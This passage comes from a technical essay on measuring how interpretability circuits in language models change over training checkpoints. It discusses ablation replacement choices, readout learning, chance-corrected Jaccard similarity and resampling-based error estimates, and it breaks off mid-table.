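*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* tested models that could not yet do the task. Each prompt has four sentences, each followed by a label such as "foo" or "bar", and a fifth sentence for the model to label. In the easier version, sentences of the same kind share a label, so two labels each appear twice. In the harder version, all four labels differ, and the model has to find a sentence of the same kind as the fifth and copy its label. The metric is the log probability of the right label minus that of a wrong one, which equals the logit difference for single-token labels.

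OLMo-2 1B never learned the harder version. Its score stayed between −3.5 and −0.5 at all six checkpoints. OLMo-2 7B reached a score of 0.86 by 630 billion tokens, with an accuracy of 67%, and scored 0.72 at 3.9 trillion. Each checkpoint was tested on only 30 prompts, so 67% is 20 right answers, and guessing between two labels would get at least 20 right about 5% of the time.

The abilities appeared in the order expected from the proposed circuit. Both models could copy a repeated label at the first checkpoint. The 1B model learned later to withhold a label when none was repeated, but the 7B model could already do this at its first checkpoint, after 42 billion tokens. Matching sentences by kind came last, and only in the 7B model.

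At the first 1B checkpoint, after 21 billion tokens, the score on the easier version was 0.11. Knocking out 16 duplicate-token heads lowered it to −1.96. This drop of 2.07 is substantial, but as a share of the intact score it is a loss of about 1,900%, which is meaningless as a measure of importance. A model can have a low score because strong components have opposing effects, and a researcher who discarded this checkpoint for poor performance would have missed that. Knocking out 16 random heads at the same checkpoint would show how much of the drop is general damage.

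The paper also describes two problems specific to immature checkpoints. The first is that an effect can have the opposite sign. In the final 1B model, removing the duplicate-token heads raised the share of harder prompts on which the model gave a label from 17% to 73%. The early 7B checkpoints behaved the same way. In the fully trained 7B model, as in Qwen3-4B, the paper's main model, removing these heads had the opposite effect. Circuit searches that rank components by absolute score would miss this reversal, because a head whose score changes from −0.5 to 0.5 keeps its rank.

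The other problem is that a model may never learn the task. Pythia-1.4B performed at chance at all six checkpoints tested, so its results are no evidence of the order in which the parts form, even though a normalised score would still have produced a curve.

### Information that the model can't yet express

All the output metrics depend on the unembedding matrix, or readout, which turns the model's final vector into logits. The readout is also learned during training. The logit difference is

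logit difference = h · (w_right − w_wrong)

where h is the final vector and each w is the readout's row for one answer. Suppose a head adds (0, 2) to h. If the difference between the two rows is (0.5, 0) early in training, the head's direct effect on the logit difference is 0. If that difference later becomes (0.3, 0.8), the effect is 1.6, although the head writes exactly the same vector.

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether something like this happens in Pythia. It trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict from the final vector whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural, and compared the probe's accuracy with that of the model's own choices between verb forms such as "is" and "are". In Pythia-6.9B, the probe was almost perfect by step 512, while the model's choices were still at chance. Probes trained on the prompt's tokens alone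 or on random numbers stayed near chance, so the original probe's accuracy didn't come just from surface features or fitting noise.

They also applied readouts from other checkpoints to the same vectors. No readout from an intermediate checkpoint recovered the right verb from the step-512 vectors in Pythia-6.9B. A later readout did, however, help predict text in general. In Pythia-1B, the readout from step 1,000 lowered the loss by 1.50 nats (the natural-log unit for loss) on vectors from step 256 and by 0.15 nats on vectors from step 512.

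Using the final readout is riskier. It raised subject–verb accuracy from 80% to 92.5% on step-1,000 vectors in Pythia-1B, but accuracy fell to 56.6% when He and colleagues rotated it to match the original readout's orientation. The final readout therefore can't be a neutral standard for every checkpoint.

A component can therefore carry the answer before patching has any visible effect on the output. This matters most between about steps 512 and 1,600 (1.1 to 3.4 billion tokens), when the Pythia readout reorganised. Induction heads emerged within this period, and name movers began to form near its end. Tigges and colleagues' test for name movers passes each head's output through the readout, so a higher score can reflect a change in the head, the readout or both. The timing of induction heads is more certain, because Xu found a strong induction pattern at 2.1 billion tokens using only attention,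 which doesn't depend on the readout.

To test whether the readout's learning speed matters, He and colleagues trained 31-million-parameter models that differed only in the readout's learning rate. They compared how well a probe and the model could predict how common the next token would be. The gap between the two closed by step 1,024 at the normal rate and at four times that rate, but took until step 2,048 at a quarter of it. They trained each version only once. The effect may also be smaller in larger models, because the readout contains about 42% of the weights in these models, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B.

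A probe shows that the information is present, but not that later components use it. A researcher could patch a head and measure the change in the probe's output, which would detect a contribution that the readout can't yet turn into a change in the logits. But the probe has to be retrained for each checkpoint, so its scale can also change between checkpoints.

### Making early scores interpretable

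The simplest improvement is to report raw effects beside normalised ones, along with the clean and corrupted averages and their standard errors. In the opening example, a reader would see 0.02 next to 0.25 and wouldn't mistake the early head for an important one. Raw effects aren't perfectly comparable across checkpoints either. Logits tend to grow during training, so a head's raw effect can grow just because all the others do.

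A researcher can also exclude checkpoints where performance is too low. The rule might require a gap of at least 1 logit and at least five standard errors. The early example fails both tests, since its gap is 0.08 and its standard error is 0.06. The researcher should set the rule before looking at the curves, because changing the cutoff can change when a circuit seems to appear. The rule should also cover checkpoints where performance is reliably below chance, as it is for Pythia-160M at step 2,000. Li and Subramani had no such cutoff for OLMo-2-1B and found its necessity scores hard to interpret for most of training.

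A performance cutoff hides anything that forms before the ability. If a head forms at step 2,000 and performance passes the cutoff at step 3,000, both will seem to appear at step 3,000. Researchers often want to know whether the head came first, and a study designed this way could never show that it did. For the excluded checkpoints, they can still report raw effects, attention patterns and probe results, none of which require dividing by performance.

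Controls with untrained models can show how much of a result comes from the method. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* includes an extreme case. The model runs on one of two prompts that differ only in their label tokens, and at every layer the keys and values at those tokens are replaced with the ones from the other prompt. The output then matches the other prompt's output exactly, which in Qwen shifted the score by −7.18. This works in any transformer, even one with random weights, because the other positions start with identical tokens and, at each layer, receive only inputs that match the other prompt's run. The patch would therefore have a normalised effect of 1 at every checkpoint, including step 0, as long as the two prompts gave different outputs. Patching only some of the layers is informative, because the result then depends on what the model has learned.

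A flexible search can also find apparent structure in an untrained network. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) tested its search method on networks with random, frozen weights that performed at chance. The method looks for directions in the hidden layer along which swapping activations changes the output in a predicted way. It found nothing in small networks, but its success rose once the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-dimensional input. Choosing the best 1,000 of 32,000 edges also gives a search a lot of freedom, so running the whole procedure at step 0 is a useful check. The comparison should use raw effects, because the gap is probably smallest at step 0.

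Random circuits provide a similar check at every checkpoint. In a Llama model with 386,713 edges, Wu and Barez found that EAP-IG circuits for individual astronomy questions did better than randomly chosen edges only once they had about 100,000 edges. But a few hundred random edges may not form a single complete path from input to output, and a circuit without one behaves like an empty circuit, which is too easy to beat. A fairer control would have the same number of edges as the circuit being tested, with every component on a path from input to output.

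If the model can't do the task, an easier version may give researchers something to measure. From the first checkpoint on, OLMo-2 1B could copy repeated labels, even though it never learned the version with four different labels. Comparing only two possible answers is also easier than requiring the right one to be the model's top prediction. But an easier task may not use the same mechanism. Copying a repeated label doesn't require the model to recognise what kind of sentence came before it, so a circuit for the easier version can show when the copying heads form, but not when the model begins to match sentences.

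## How does the replacement activation shape the curve over training?

The score from an ablation depends on the value that replaces the component's output. A head's output on a prompt x has two parts:

output(x) = μ + δ(x)

An attention head's output on a prompt x can be written as μ + δ(x), where μ is the head's average output over a set of prompts and δ(x) is the part specific to x. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads that emerge when developers train models to reason, uses this split to explain why two common ablations give different results. Setting the output to zero removes both parts, while substituting the mean removes only δ(x).

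Researchers have five main options:

| Replacement | What the score measures |
|---|---|
| Zero | The effect of losing the head altogether, including its constant output |
| Mean over a dataset | The effect of losing whatever varies across that dataset |
| Value from a corrupted prompt | The effect of the detail that differs between two prompts |
| Value from a run with noisy inputs | The effect of scrambling the key words |
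| Optimal constant | The damage that remains with the least harmful constant |

During training, μ, δ(x) and the layers that read them all change, so a head's curve can rise or fall even when the information the head carries stays the same.

### Zero and a growing constant

A normalisation step rescales the final vector before the readout turns it into logits. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) describes this step as dividing the vector by its length. A component can therefore change every logit by making the vector longer or shorter, even if it writes in a direction that the readout ignores.

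Suppose the final vector has only two entries, and

logit difference = 10 × first entry / length of the vector

On a clean prompt, the intact model produces (3, 4). The length is 5, so the logit difference is 6. One head contributes 1 to the first entry, and this is its task signal. When the other answer is right it contributes −1, so the signal averages to zero over a balanced set of prompts. The head also writes a constant −c to the second entry. As c grows during training, other components offset it, so the model's output never changes. Replacing the head's output lowers the logit difference by these amounts:

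| Replacement | c = 0 | c = 2 | c = 4 | c = 6 (final model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.53 | 2.84 | 3.57 | 4.04 |
| Mean from the same checkpoint | 1.53 | 1.53 | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| Mean from the final model | −1.07 | −4.00 | −1.07 | 1.53 |

In the final model, zeroing the head leaves the vector (2, 10), which has length 10.2, so the logit difference falls to 1.96. By this measure, the head is more than two and a half times as important as it was at the start, although its task signal is the same.

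A constant can also have the opposite effect. If the head and the other components each write +2 to the second entry, zeroing the head leaves (2, 2) and raises the logit difference to 7.07, so the head seems to harm performance. This can also happen inside the network, because attention heads and MLP blocks normalise their inputs too.

*Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) repeats an extreme example from Nanda, a head that always adds 100 to the residual stream. Zeroing that head could badly damage the model even though the head's output doesn't depend on the prompt. The paper therefore tested the first-layer heads of a small transformer by replacing their outputs with means, and the mean squared error rose only from 0.0001 to 0.0002.

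Studies of training often use zeros anyway. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) zeroed each of the 16 heads in a four-layer transformer before, during and after a sudden improvement on its task. Before the improvement, zeroing any one head raised the loss by at most 0.02 nats. Midway through, zeroing the most important head raised it by 1.41 nats in one version of the task, and afterwards zeroing any first-layer head raised it by 3.1 to 3.7 nats. The paper attributes the late values to these heads' role in reading the input, but the loss would rise similarly if later layers had come to depend on the heads' constant outputs. The paper warns that zeroing gives later layers inputs unlike any they received in training, and leaves mean replacement to future work.

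In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), zeroing four selected heads late in training cut accuracy on a test task from 84% to 15%, while zeroing four others left it at 85%. Both ablations raised the model's overall loss by about 0.1, so general damage can't explain the difference. Even with this control, the drop might come partly from losing a constant that the task needs, because zeroing a head removes its average output as well as the part that varies with the input.

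Holding the attention weights fixed doesn't help either, because zeroing still removes the constant. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) compared ordinary zeroing with a version that keeps all attention weights at their values from an intact run, and got similar results. Knock-on changes in attention therefore probably don't explain that study's findings.

### Recomputing the mean

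Mean ablation avoids the problem only if the mean comes from the checkpoint under test. The last row of the table uses the final model's mean at every checkpoint. At c = 2, the head writes −2 to the second entry, but the replacement writes −6. The second entry falls from 4 to 0, and the logit difference rises to 10. A researcher using this mean would conclude that the head does harm for most of training and becomes useful only at the end.

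Replacing a head's activation at an earlier checkpoint with its mean from the final checkpoint removes δ(x) but also adds μ(final) − μ(now). This added term is zero at the final checkpoint, so the curve can show a trend even if the head's role never changes. In a real model, the two means may also point in different directions.

The researcher should compute the mean activation over the same prompts at every checkpoint. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* found that the IOI circuit's faithfulness rose steadily with the number of prompts in the average. A mean over few prompts still reflects the particular names in them. If a head's output varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 2, the typical error in its mean is 0.76 with seven prompts and 0.2 with 100. As a head learns to encode names more strongly, that standard deviation can grow and increase the error,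 even with a fixed number of prompts.

Prompt length can cause a similar leak. Li and Janson averaged activations over 20,000 prompts separately at each token position, but few prompts are long enough to reach the last positions. If only one does, the "mean" there is that prompt's own activation. They solved this by pooling positions from the shortest prompt's length onwards.

*Thinking Sparks!* uses zero ablation partly because mean ablation barely distinguished between groups of heads in a pilot on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. That is reasonable if the aim is to measure the effect of turning the heads off completely. But if the groups differ mainly in their constant outputs, a small difference under mean ablation is the correct result for a study of the information the heads carry.

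### When the corrupted prompt is a weak contrast

Patching in the activation from a corrupted prompt also leaves the constant in place, provided both prompts produce the same constant. In the two-entry example, this patch changes the signal from 1 to −1, and the logit difference drops by 3.57 at every checkpoint. This is more than twice the drop from mean ablation, because the patch removes evidence for the right answer and also adds evidence for the wrong one.

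Li and Janson call the loss of information deletion and the insertion of misleading information spoofing. Spoofing can account for more of the score as a model becomes more confident. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and relies entirely on one component. If that component's information disappears, an ideal model should fall back to 50% for each answer. If the researcher instead inserts the activation from a prompt with the opposite answer, the two probabilities swap. The KL divergence from the original prediction is then:

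| Original probability of the right answer | Information deleted | Opposite activation inserted |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.020 | 0.081 |
| 99% | 0.64 | 4.50 |

Inserting the opposite activation does about four times as much damage as deletion in the first case, and seven times as much in the second. A curve based on corrupted prompts can therefore rise more steeply than the amount of information lost.

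Early in training, corrupting a prompt changes a head's output only slightly, because a head that hasn't learned where to attend spreads its attention roughly evenly. Changing one token in a 15-token prompt changes only about a fifteenth of the mixture it copies. In the finished GPT-2 small, Zhang and Nanda found that name mover heads put 58% of their attention on the right name. Changing which name is repeated redirects that attention to the other name, so the patch changes much more of what these heads copy.

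A head with a patching score near zero at an early checkpoint may still perform a computation necessary for both prompts. Zero ablation, or mean ablation over a varied dataset, might reveal this.

The result also depends on which detail of the prompt is changed. Zhang and Nanda missed most of the three name movers when they corrupted only the second mention of the repeated name, but almost every technique found all three when they corrupted that name's first mention and the other name. This choice could also affect when a circuit seems to appear. Dahiya and Blondin found that Pythia models learn to copy names before they learn to suppress the repeated one, so changing the names could reveal a copying head at a checkpoint where changing only the repetition would not.

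### Noise

Adding noise saves the researcher from writing a corrupted prompt. The researcher adds random numbers to the embeddings of the key tokens, then patches in clean activations as usual. The noise level is usually three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings, which change during training, so the researcher has to recalculate it at every checkpoint. Even then, the same multiple may not disrupt the model equally at every checkpoint, because the method is highly sensitive to the noise level (*How to use and interpret activation patching*, 2024).

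Noise may also break the mechanism under study. Zhang and Nanda found that after noise was added in GPT-2 small, the name movers put 26% of their attention on the right name and 21% on the other. We would expect a nearly even split if the noise merely hid which name was repeated. A stronger test was to restore the values of the S-inhibition heads. This recovered the whole logit difference after an ordinary name swap, with a normalised effect of 1.04, but only 0.49 after noise. Zhang and Nanda tentatively conclude that noise disrupts the name movers in other ways. If so, a noise-based curve could change because the mechanism becomes more or less fragile, even if each head carries the same information.

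### The least harmful constant

Li and Janson designed optimal ablation to minimise spoofing. They replace a component's output with the constant

a\* = the value of a that minimises the average KL(intact model, model with the output set to a)

where the average runs over the task's prompts. No replacement chosen independently of the prompt can do less damage on average. Zero and the mean are both constants, so neither can beat the best one. An activation from a randomly chosen prompt amounts to picking a constant at random, and the average damage over many constants can't be lower than the damage from the best.

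On IOI, they compared the methods for all 156 heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation, and 18% as much as substituting an activation from a random prompt. By their reasoning, about 89% of a typical zero-ablation score came from the replacement rather than the loss of information. They also compared each method's ranking of the components with the ranking from paired prompts with unrelated names. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

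The choice of replacement activation also affected which circuits scored well. With 1,000 edges, the best circuit under optimal ablation had 32% lower loss than the best one under paired prompts, and 62% lower than the best one under mean ablation. Some of this difference is expected, because optimal ablation uses constants chosen to minimise the loss.

Optimal ablation can also give a useful head a score of zero. In the two-entry example, the best constant reduces the second entry, making the vector (2, 2.67). The logit difference returns to 6, so the head's score is zero at every checkpoint. The constant makes up for the missing signal by amplifying the signal from other components. Li and Janson acknowledge a related risk, that their method may bring out mechanisms the model doesn't normally use for the task, though they consider this unlikely for complex tasks.

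A researcher studying training has to fit new constants at each checkpoint. Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. If the fit is poorer at some checkpoints, components will look more important there. The method is also incompatible with ACDC and EAP, because the best constants depend on which other edges are missing, and refitting them for every candidate circuit would take too much compute.

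### How much the choice matters in finished models

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* tested the hand-made IOI circuit with different replacement activations. In whole-head ablations, activations from individual prompts with unrelated names gave significantly lower faithfulness than averages over such prompts. In edge ablations, the difference was not statistically significant. Varying the replacement together with other choices, such as which token positions to ablate, produced scores from below 0% to above 100%.

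The paper also explains why ACDC did poorly with corrupted activations on tiny transformers with a known algorithm. One of these models computes what proportion of the tokens so far are "x". One of its edges carries only the tokens' positions, which are the same for every prompt. An activation from a corrupted prompt still contains these positions, so the model doesn't need the edge's clean value, but replacing the activation with zero removes them and makes the edge essential. Conmy and colleagues had compared ACDC's circuits with reference circuits that assumed zeros. When the reference circuits assumed corrupted activations instead, ACDC and two other methods recovered them perfectly.

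The replacement can also change where a mechanism appears to be. On factual recall in GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found a clear peak in the MLP blocks around layer 16 when they used noise, but the peak was two to five times lower when they swapped in a similar subject. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, however, the swap gave the sharper result.

Li and Subramani found much closer agreement between zero and mean ablation. They took circuits from five finished models, removed each one with both methods, and compared the drops in accuracy. For circuits of heads and MLP blocks, the correlation was 0.97. Average necessity for the EAP-IG circuits was 0.56 with zeros and 0.59 with means. The results agreed less closely for circuits of individual neurons, with correlations of 0.86 for EAP-IG and 0.80 for RelP. In one Llama model, the necessity of the RelP neuron circuits fell from 0.49 with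 zeros to 0.36 with means.

These results don't contradict the large differences that Li and Janson found, because Li and Subramani removed whole circuits and measured accuracy. Removing dozens of important components at once may ruin performance whatever replaces them, while the damage from removing a single head can depend much more on the replacement. Li and Subramani also used the same circuits for both ablations, so they didn't test whether the replacement changes which components a search finds. They didn't repeat the comparison on the OLMo-2-1B checkpoints.

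In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) ablated heads at several checkpoints of Pythia models. They measured how well the cosine distance between two representations of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", predicts people's ratings of how related the meanings are. Ablating the selected heads made the predictions worse, particularly in the 14-million-parameter model. A constant that a head adds to both representations can still affect this measure, even though it doesn't use the readout. For example, the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) have a cosine distance of 1, but if a head adds 3 to the third entry of both, the distance falls to 0.1.

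The evidence that the replacement activation matters therefore comes mainly from finished models. Its effect on the shape of a curve over training is inferred from how the methods work, and the size of that effect in real training runs is uncertain.

### What a researcher can hold fixed

A researcher can use the same prompts, prompt pairs, token positions and rule for computing the replacement at every checkpoint. For a mean, the rule includes the number of prompts and how to handle prompts of different lengths. For noise, it includes the multiple of the standard deviation and the random seed. For optimal ablation, it includes the number of fitting steps.

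Comparing zero ablation with mean ablation can help explain why a head's score changes over training. If the score rises under zero ablation but stays flat under mean ablation, the constant part of the head's output, or the model's dependence on it, has probably grown. If both scores rise, the varying part of the output probably matters more as well. One pass over the dataset gives the means for all heads, so most of the extra work is repeating the ablations.

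For each head, it also helps to plot the length of μ relative to the residual stream, the typical size of δ(x), and the distance between the head's clean and corrupted activations. If that distance is close to zero, a patching score near zero is weak evidence about the head's importance.

Across checkpoints, the researcher can't keep constant what the replacement removes, how far it is from the head's normal output, or how later layers respond to it. Even a replacement of all zeros ends up ten times as far from the head's average output if that average grows from length 1 to length 10 during training.

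## How much of the difference between two checkpoints is estimation error?

Circuits found at two checkpoints will almost always differ, but so will circuits found at the same checkpoint with different samples of prompts. A difference between checkpoints is evidence that the model changed only if it is larger than the differences between samples at one checkpoint. Checking this requires repeating the search on several samples at each checkpoint. The best measurements of how much circuits vary between samples come from fully trained models.

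### Resampling the prompts

Méloux and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version on IOI, subject–verb agreement and Greater-Than. They used bootstrap resampling, which draws n prompts at random with replacement from a dataset of n, so some prompts repeat and about 37% don't appear at all. They made 100 such datasets, ran EAP-IG on each, and calculated the Jaccard similarity between every pair of resulting circuits. Two bootstrap datasets differ about as much as two fresh samples of the same size would, so the results estimate the error from having a limited number of prompts.

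The average similarity was 0.561. For circuits of equal size, that means sharing about 72% of their edges. The average covers eight combinations of model and task, which varied widely:

| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Greater-Than | – | 0.42 | 0.33 |

The perfect score looks suspicious because the same entry lists a KL divergence of zero between the circuit and the model, even though their answers differed on 8% of prompts. Without that entry, the average would be 0.50.

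Part of the instability comes from differences between individual prompts. On IOI and Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues also patched every edge exactly. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean, and for EAP scores it was often larger than the mean. Averaging over 70 prompts reduces these to standard errors of about 6% and 12% of the mean. But a circuit search keeps or drops each edge based on its average, so even a small error can move an edge across the cutoff.

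Resampling doesn't detect an error that recurs in every sample. If EAP underestimates an edge's effect on every prompt, the estimates from all 100 datasets will be too low. If the size of that error changes during training, the edge's effect will seem to change too, and the error bars will be misleadingly narrow.

Similarity was higher when the researchers generated new datasets instead of resampling (0.790) or paraphrased the prompts (0.799). They suggest that the general mechanism is fairly robust to these changes. However, new datasets of the same size should differ by at least as much as bootstrap samples do. On IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, the circuits disagreed with the model on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap experiment but only 15% with new datasets. Resampling alone is unlikely to cause such a gap, so the datasets probably differed in other ways, such as their size or wording.

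Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable if its average similarity exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. Only the suspicious entry in the table meets this criterion.

All three models were fully trained, so applying these results to earlier checkpoints is an inference. Early circuits could be noisier because the behaviour they are supposed to explain is weak. But Li and Subramani found that prompts reused the same components most early in OLMo-2-1B's training, and when prompts rely on similar components, it matters less which ones the researcher samples. The noise could therefore rise or fall during training, and an estimate of it from the final model may not hold for earlier checkpoints.

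### Changing the settings

Changing the method can change the circuit even more than changing the sample does. Méloux and colleagues ran seven configurations of EAP and its variants on the instruction-tuned Llama model and measured each circuit's similarity to the median circuit. On Greater-Than, the similarity was only 0.086 for a configuration that took the median of scores across prompts instead of their sum and used corrupted activations instead of means. On IOI, the lowest similarity was 0.071, for a method that averages only the clean and corrupted gradients.

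These circuits were tiny. The two Greater-Than circuits had 10 and 28 edges and shared three, so their overlap was 3/35 of the distinct edges. The two IOI circuits had nine and six edges and shared one, for an overlap of 1/14, which a second shared edge would have more than doubled. The IOI circuits' outputs also differed from the model's on 69% of prompts, so their low overlap may only mean that both circuits were poor. The low Greater-Than overlap is more worrying because both circuits' outputs matched the model's on about 80% of prompts.

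The strength of the corruption also matters. In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues added random noise to the token embeddings at nine amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. The relative spread of the Jaccard similarities was greatest near 0.2. Because embeddings change during training, a fixed amplitude could fall within this unstable range at one checkpoint and outside it at another.

Li and Subramani found that changing the method can alter a circuit more than changing the task. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average similarity of 0.23, compared with 0.56 between EAP-IG circuits for different tasks. Both figures are for attention heads and MLP blocks, not edges. Circuit size doesn't explain the gap. On addition in Llama-3.2-3B, for example, the two methods' circuits had about 57 and 47 components, so their similarity could have been as high as 0.82. EAP-IG tends to select MLP blocks,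 which made up more than 90% of its circuits in two Gemma models, and this partly explains why its circuits for different tasks are similar.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied seven choices at once on IOI in GPT-2 small, including the search method, the replacement activation, the metric and the prompt sample, using only options from published implementations. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. The similarity between pairs of these circuits averaged 0.14, with a median of 0.04. Mahale also described each circuit by its size and by whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers. The descriptions differed for 73% of pairs. The most common description was a large circuit in early layers, followed by a small circuit in late layers.

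Standardising the metric reduced that disagreement from 73% to 59%, while standardising the prompt sample reduced it by less than 0.1 percentage points. Sampling error may still matter, because a circuit can lose many edges and keep the same description.

A study of training normally uses the same settings at every checkpoint, so disagreement between settings doesn't add random noise to its curve, though the curve may depend on which settings were chosen. A researcher can test this by repeating the analysis with a second method at a few checkpoints. If EAP-IG and RelP find different circuits but both find a large change between the same two checkpoints, the timing of that change is more credible than either circuit.

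### How chance and circuit size affect Jaccard similarity

Two circuits can overlap by chance. Suppose a model has N components and each circuit contains a random fraction p of them. On average, the circuits share p²N components. Together they contain 2pN − p²N, because adding the two sizes counts the shared components twice. Their similarity is therefore about

chance similarity = p²N / (2pN − p²N) = p / (2 − p)

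Two circuits whose components are picked at random have an expected Jaccard similarity of about 0.03 if each contains 5% of the model's components, 0.14 at 25% and 0.33 at 50%. If circuits grow from 5% to 50% of the model during training, their similarity can therefore rise from 0.03 to 0.33 even if the search picks components at random.

The effect can be much stronger for components than for edges. Mahale notes that 1,000 random edges in GPT-2 small touch all 156 heads and MLP blocks. Two such circuits would have a similarity of 1 by component but less than 0.02 by edge. The Jaccard curves for Pythia measure similarity by component, so they need a chance baseline based on the number of components in each circuit.

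Size also limits similarity from above. If one circuit has a items and a larger one has b, they can share at most a items, and together they contain at least b. Therefore

maximum similarity = a / b

For a circuit that doubles in size, this gives the maximum of 0.5 mentioned earlier.

This limit explains part of the low overlap in Mahale's study, where circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. In about 18% of the pairs, one circuit has 10 edges and the other has 10,000, so their similarity can't exceed 0.001. Even if every smaller circuit had been part of every larger one, the average similarity would have been only about 0.29, given the number of circuits of each size. The observed average of 0.14 is still low, but it is fairer to compare it with 0.29 than with 1.

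Circuit size can even reverse a comparison. Overall, descriptions of Mahale's circuits disagreed 73% of the time, compared with 68% for random circuits of the same sizes. When the comparison was limited to circuits of equal size and the descriptions included only the layers, the rates were 27% for Mahale's circuits and 38% for random ones.

The easiest remedy is to keep the same number of items at every checkpoint. If the size has to vary, a researcher can rescale the similarity J:

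corrected similarity = (J − chance) / (maximum − chance)

After correcting for the overlap expected by chance, a Jaccard similarity of 0.50 between two circuits of equal size becomes 0.49 if each contains 5% of the model's components, but only 0.25 if each contains half. It also helps to report the share of the smaller circuit's components that the larger one contains, which is 100% if a circuit grows and keeps all its original components.

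### A comparison with error bars

Suppose circuits from two checkpoints have a similarity of 0.50, while circuits from different prompt samples at one checkpoint have an average similarity of 0.56. All the circuits are the same size.

If the similarity of 0.50 between the two checkpoints' circuits comes from a single search at each checkpoint, it is not evidence of change. In Méloux and colleagues' bootstrap results for GPT-2 small on IOI, the similarities had a standard deviation of 0.125. With that spread, about a third of the pairs of circuits from a single checkpoint would have a similarity of 0.50 or lower.

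A better test uses ten separate samples of prompts and runs the search on all ten at both checkpoints:

1. Compare circuits from different samples at the same checkpoint. This gives 45 pairs per checkpoint, or 90 in total.
2. Compare each circuit from the first checkpoint with the circuits from the other nine samples at the second. This also gives 90 pairs.
3. Subtract the second average from the first.
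4. Leave out one sample at a time, recalculate the difference, and use the spread of the ten results to estimate its standard error.

Each circuit appears in many pairs, so the pairs aren't independent. Dividing 0.125 by the square root of 90 would give a standard error of 0.013, which could be much too small. The leave-one-out calculation avoids this by treating each sample as a unit. Here are two possible results for the example:

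| Same checkpoint | Different checkpoints | Difference | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.02 to 0.10 |
| 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.16 |

Only the first result is evidence that the circuits changed, and even there most of the apparent change is noise. A similarity of 0.56 means that 28% of a circuit's edges are missing from the other circuit, and 0.50 means that 33% are. About 85% of the apparent turnover would therefore occur without any training. This split is rough because noise and real change don't simply add up.

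A permutation test can check the result without assuming a particular distribution. Within each prompt sample, the researcher randomly swaps the two checkpoint labels and recalculates the difference. If the observed difference is larger than almost all the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. Three samples allow only four distinct arrangements, so the p-value can't fall below 0.25. Reaching the usual 5% level takes at least six samples.

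For circuits of a fixed size, the comparison also has a simple meaning. Let p be the share of samples in which the search selects an edge at the first checkpoint, and q the share at the second. The average number of shared edges within a checkpoint, minus the average number between checkpoints, is

½ × [sum over edges of (p − q)²]

An edge selected in 95% of samples at one checkpoint and 5% at the other contributes 0.405. A borderline edge that goes from 55% to 45% contributes 0.005, so 81 of these contribute as much as the first edge. The result is zero only if every edge is equally likely to be selected at both checkpoints. A positive result can also mean that the search became noisier, so the researcher should report the similarity within each checkpoint separately.

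The closest existing example of this test compares kinds of prompts instead of checkpoints. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, used a copying task in which a finished Pythia model reads a sequence of unrelated words, then some other words, then the start of the sequence again, and has to continue it. They sorted the words into four frequency bands by how common they are in the training data, and added a control set drawn from all four. For each of these five conditions, they ran ACDC on three separate samples of prompts. Circuits from the same band were more alike than circuits from different bands:

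| Model | Same band | Different bands | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.032 (0.023 to 0.042) |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.032 (0.024 to 0.041) |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.016 (0.010 to 0.022) |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.013 (0.003 to 0.023) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.019 (0.008 to 0.030) |

The band has a real effect in every model, but the effect is small compared with the noise. Without the repeated samples, a similarity of 0.366 in Pythia-1.4B would seem to show that the model handles common and rare words very differently.

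### Using the same prompts and keeping the scores

Using the same prompts at every checkpoint makes it easier to measure changes in an edge's score. A prompt that gives an unusually high score at one checkpoint often does so at the next, and part of this error cancels when the researcher subtracts one score from the other. With n prompts, the standard error of the difference is

√[(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂) / n]

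where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations across prompts at the two checkpoints, and ρ is the correlation between a prompt's two scores. Suppose both standard deviations are 0.10, the correlation is 0.8 and there are 70 prompts. The standard error is then 0.008. With different prompts at each checkpoint, the last term disappears and the standard error is 0.017. Getting it back down to 0.008 would take five times as many prompts.

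The same cancellation can distort a comparison of circuits. Suppose the circuits compared across checkpoints were found with the same prompts, but those compared within a checkpoint were found with different prompts. Only the within-checkpoint comparison would include the full sampling error, so circuits could look more alike across checkpoints than within one, even if the model changed. The test above therefore never compares two circuits from the same sample. It still uses the same ten samples at both checkpoints, so an unusual sample affects the circuits at both.

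A researcher can reduce the noise further by comparing scores instead of lists of selected edges. Suppose a search keeps the top two of three edges:

| Edge | First sample | Second sample |
|---|---|---|
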